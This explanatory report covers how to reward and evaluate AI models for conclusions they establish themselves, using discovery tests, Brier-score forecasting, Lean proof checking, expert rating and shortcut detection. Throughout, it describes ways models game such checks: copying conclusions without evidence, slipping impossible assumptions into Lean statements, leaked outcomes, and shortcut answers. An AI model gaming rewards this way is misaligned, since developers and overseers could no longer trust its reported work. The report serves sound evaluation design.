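Even when a source states the conclusion, a developer may want to know whether the model can also establish it. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated world. An agent first learns a false theory that every visible object works independently at its own rate. In fact, several objects can share one hidden "individual" that takes turns among them. The agent has 200 actions, such as reading an instrument or altering an object, to work out why the whole world regularly stalls.

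The world contains eighteen findings, each of which pairs a piece of evidence with an inference. An agent gets credit for a finding only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The event log shows that the agent produced the evidence, for example by reading an instrument before and after altering an object.
2. A judge model finds the inference in the agent's notes and quotes the words that state it.

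In half of the episodes, the agent also receives a document describing the hidden law in general terms. The document states the inference for four of the findings, so for those four the judge must also confirm that the notes tie the inference to named objects and observed readings. An agent that copies the document into its notes therefore gets no credit.

When the evidence was scattered across the world, the document raised the number of interventions agents requested per episode from 5.0 to 14.8. But averaged over all conditions, it added only about one finding out of eighteen.

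A score that counted stated conclusions without checking for evidence would have credited the agents with discoveries they had only read about. Li and colleagues also counted three larger changes of theory whenever the notes stated them, with or without evidence. Agents with the document stated 2.2 of the three on average, but they held the full evidence for any of them in only 3 of 261 episodes. Without the document, the eleven models in the main comparison rejected the original theory in 46% of episodes on average but never stated either of the two changes needed to replace it.

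At the end, the agent must predict three instrument readings after an intervention it hasn't seen. No system got all three right within 200 actions. With 600 actions, Claude Fable 5.1 did so once, in an episode that supplied both the document and aligned evidence. A model that received the complete reference record in one prompt also failed.

An agent might game the findings score by putting a real but irrelevant reading beside a copied law, and catching this depends on the judge. Three experts jointly labelled 51 examples to test the judge. Its agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.88 on whether the notes stated an inference but 0.75 on whether they tied the inference to observations. The paper also prints the hidden law in full, so future models may learn it during training.

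### Forecasts and the cost of hedging

A forecast needs no withheld document, because nobody knows the answer when the model gives it. The model states a probability p that an event will happen, and the outcome y is later 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score of the forecast is

(p − y)²

and lower is better. A model that answers every question with "it may happen", at 50%, always scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes. Now suppose a second model gives ten events an 80% chance each, and eight of them happen. It scores 0.04 on those eight and 0.64 on the other two, for an average of 0.16.

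If the event's real chance is q, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster controls only the second part, which is zero when p equals q. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest probability gives the best expected score.

| Real chance of the event | Honest forecast | Always 50% | Always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
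| 95% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Under a support score, hedging a claim makes it easier to pass and carries no penalty. Here, a hedge of 50% carries a penalty of (0.5 − q)², where q is the real chance that the claim is true. The penalty is 0.09 when that chance is 80%. When the evidence is weak and the chance is 60%, the penalty is only 0.01, compared with 0.16 for claiming certainty.

The developer has to choose events that the rival explanations predict differently. One good question is whether lead will rise above 10 parts per billion when the plant bypasses the filters for maintenance in September. A model should give that a high probability if it attributes the fall in lead to the filters, and a low one if it attributes the fall to a new well. Asking whether lead will stay below 5 parts per billion this summer is a poor test of the filters, because the answer would probably be yes even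 if a change of well had caused the fall.

### Training on what happened next

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a variant of GRPO to train GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about past news events, showing it only information from before each outcome. They compared five proper scoring rules as rewards and tested the trained models on 965 other questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

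| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |

The logarithmic rule gives a score of log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't, so a confident mistake gets an especially low score.

The gain looks more meaningful against a better baseline than 0.25. Only 28.5% of the events in the test set happened, so a model that gave every event a 28.5% chance would score 0.204. The untrained model scored 9% better than that, and the Brier-trained model scored 19% better. Training seems to have mostly taught the model to give better-calibrated probabilities, since the chance that it ranked an event that happened above one that didn't rose only from 72% to 75%.

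Questions with open-ended answers bring back a different way of avoiding commitment. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained models on questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model gives an answer and a probability q that it is right, and a Brier-style reward pays

1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

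Under this reward, a model that honestly reports its probability q of being right scores q² on average. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average, barely more than the 0 for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. Models trained on this reward answered "Unknown" in about 40% of samples. Chandak and colleagues then added 1 point for a right answer, which raises the average score of the same guess to 0.11. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4% of samples, and accuracy rose. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still has no reason to misreport it.

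The main way a model can cheat is by having already seen the outcome. Over 40% of the automatically written questions that Chandak and colleagues selected contained their own answers, and training without removing these leaks made the model worse. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that a model's original training data may also contain the outcome of a past event. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) says that repeated training on the same questions can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and treats this as a sign that the model has stopped reasoning properly.

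Training on events that are still unresolved avoids leaked outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains this way and uses the Brier score as a reward once each event is settled. Accuracy generally improved over eight consecutive days of training. The method requires waiting for each outcome, which is practical for next week's news but not for a drug's effects over twenty years.

### What a proof checker leaves open

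Mathematicians can check a new conclusion without waiting. Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, it checks them down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. It accepts a correct proof of a new theorem even if the theorem resembles nothing in print.

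In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, about 45% of them with Lean code. This is strong evidence of what a model can establish beyond its sources, but a reader still has to check what the code proves. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the Xena Project, which helps mathematicians learn Lean, reports that for around 38 of 290 theorems the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. In one case, a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, the code proves a corollary instead, and OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise.

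Lean code can seem to state the right theorem when it doesn't. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, though it would reject any proof of it. A more dangerous mistake for a reward is for a model to add an assumption that can never hold, because the theorem then becomes trivially true and Lean will accept a short proof. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor therefore advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements, even if a model writes the proofs.

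Even reading the statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom recently proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

Lean also accepts a proof that 1 + 1 = 2, and a textbook theorem copied word for word. Rewarding a model for each verified theorem would therefore encourage trivia and restatement, much as a support score does. To prevent this, the developer has to choose the open problem, fix its formal statement before the model starts, and reward only a proof of that statement. A person still has to judge whether the problem was worth solving.

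### Asking experts

Experts can assess conclusions that have no answer key and no formal statement, but they need to judge separately whether each conclusion is new, sound and useful. "The water is now safe to drink" would be new and useful if it were sound. The conclusion that lead fell by 69% is sound, but it is new only in the sense that nobody had done the subtraction and division.

Novelty has several meanings. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) assess correctness, significance and originality separately. They quote two reactions to an OpenAI result about where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero. One commentator saw "nothing much" in the way of originality, while the mathematician Frank Calegari thought nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without proving the full Riemann hypothesis. Both could be right, since a surprising theorem can come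 from familiar methods. A rating form should therefore specify whether the conclusion or the method has to be new.

Raters often disagree even on simpler judgments, as experts did when they compared pairs of reports for DeepResearch Bench. Many studies hide this disagreement. Li and colleagues, for example, had their three experts agree on labels together. Two people should rate each conclusion separately, without knowing which system wrote it, and the results should include how often they disagreed.

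Expert rating takes too long to use as a routine training reward. At ten minutes an answer, one expert would need about 4,900 hours to rate eight answers to each of the 3,689 questions in Pham and colleagues' GRPO runs. Auditing 200 answers before a release is feasible, since it takes about 33 hours of expert time, or 67 if two experts rate each answer.

A language model is a much cheaper judge of novelty, but it may be biased against new conclusions. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gives an example of someone asking GPT-6-Sol whether anyone has studied a particular question about predicting what personal information people will share. The model replies "Yes—substantially" and describes the broad claim as "difficult to present as new". In a separate judgment with the same evidence, the same model answers that nobody has studied the question and puts the probability of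 prior study at 30%. A reward based on the first kind of reply would penalize new conclusions for resembling old ones.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

The main objection to rewarding outcomes is that a model can reach the right answer by a bad method. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined how often this happens in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for solutions that replaced the reasoning a problem was meant to test with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or trying numbers until one fitted. They found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. The last figure fell to 26.3% when they counted only the strongest version of each model family.

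Those percentages cover both right and wrong solutions. Among answers that received credit, the share that used a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. Discounting the shortcut answers changes the ranking of the best models.

| Model | Right answers | Right answers without a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 40.4% |
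| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 5.7% |

An answer reached by a shortcut can still be proven right. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to produce it. A model estimated the size of the primes from the number's sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory, and the result is poor evidence of that skill. But the multiplication proves that the answer is right, because a number has only one prime factorization. Checking one property of a guessed chemical compound doesn't prove the guess right, because other compounds might have the same property.

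The measured rates are also uncertain. Ren and colleagues used a panel of models to detect shortcuts. Judged against expert labels, the panel missed 39% of shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms in that sample. But at the same error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses if shortcuts made up less than about 30% of solutions. The steep rise in shortcuts with difficulty is more convincing than any single rate.

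They also told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and to say so if they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest version of the instruction, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of problems they solved correctly without a shortcut fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. So more than half of the drop in accuracy came from losing correct answers that used shortcuts, and the rest came from losing properly reasoned ones.

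Forecasting has the same weakness, because the rewards Turtel and colleagues used depend only on the final probability and the outcome. Chandak and colleagues point out that incorrect reasoning still has about a 50% chance of success on a yes-or-no question, so training will often reinforce it.

### Combining the outcome with the steps

A developer can narrow the gap by requiring both a right answer and steps that pass a check. Suppose half of a model's answers rest on sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the other half rest on unsound reasoning, which gives it 50% of the time. Suppose also that the step checker is about as accurate as Ren and colleagues' panel, accepting 83% of sound arguments and 39% of unsound ones, and that its errors are unrelated to whether the answer is right.

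| Rule for accepting an answer | Accepted answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 50% |
| Right outcome | 64% |
| Steps pass | 68% |
| Right outcome and steps pass | 79% |

The combined rule also rejects a quarter of the sound answers, either because they turned out wrong or because the checker made a mistake. A better checker would help, and so would outcomes that are harder to guess. If the developer asks for three independent predictions instead of one, all three are right only 12.5% of the time when the reasoning is unsound, compared with 73% when it is sound. Even without a step check, 85% of the accepted answers would then rest on sound reasoning. ULTRADISCOVERY's final test is similar, and its exact readings are far harder to guess than yes-or-no answers.

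The combination needs care when the reward can be negative. A Brier reward runs from −1 for the worst forecast to 0 for a perfect one. If the developer multiplies it by 0 when the steps fail, an answer with bad steps gets the best possible score, and training would favor bad arguments. That answer should instead get −1, the penalty that Turtel and colleagues and *FutureWorld* give for a forecast that isn't a valid probability.

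For some questions, neither the outcome nor the whole argument is open to checking.

| Question about the water plant | Outcome to check | Steps to check |
|---|---|---|
| How far did lead fall? | The calculation | Yes |
| Will lead rise when the plant bypasses the filters? | Yes, in September | Mostly |
| Did the filters cause the fall? | Only with a comparison or a bypass test | Mostly, apart from the assumption that nothing else changed |
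| Would a different manager have replaced the filters sooner? | No | Hardly any |
| Should the town have replaced old pipes instead? | No | The costs and lead levels, but not how to weigh them |

Neither observation nor retrieved text can settle the last two questions. Experts can check the facts in an answer and judge whether its argument is reasonable, but they may disagree because their values differ, not because one of them has made a mistake. Averaging their ratings into one reward would train the model to favor whatever view most raters held. For such questions, a developer can reward accurate premises and a clear account of what the conclusion depends on, without scoring the conclusion itself.
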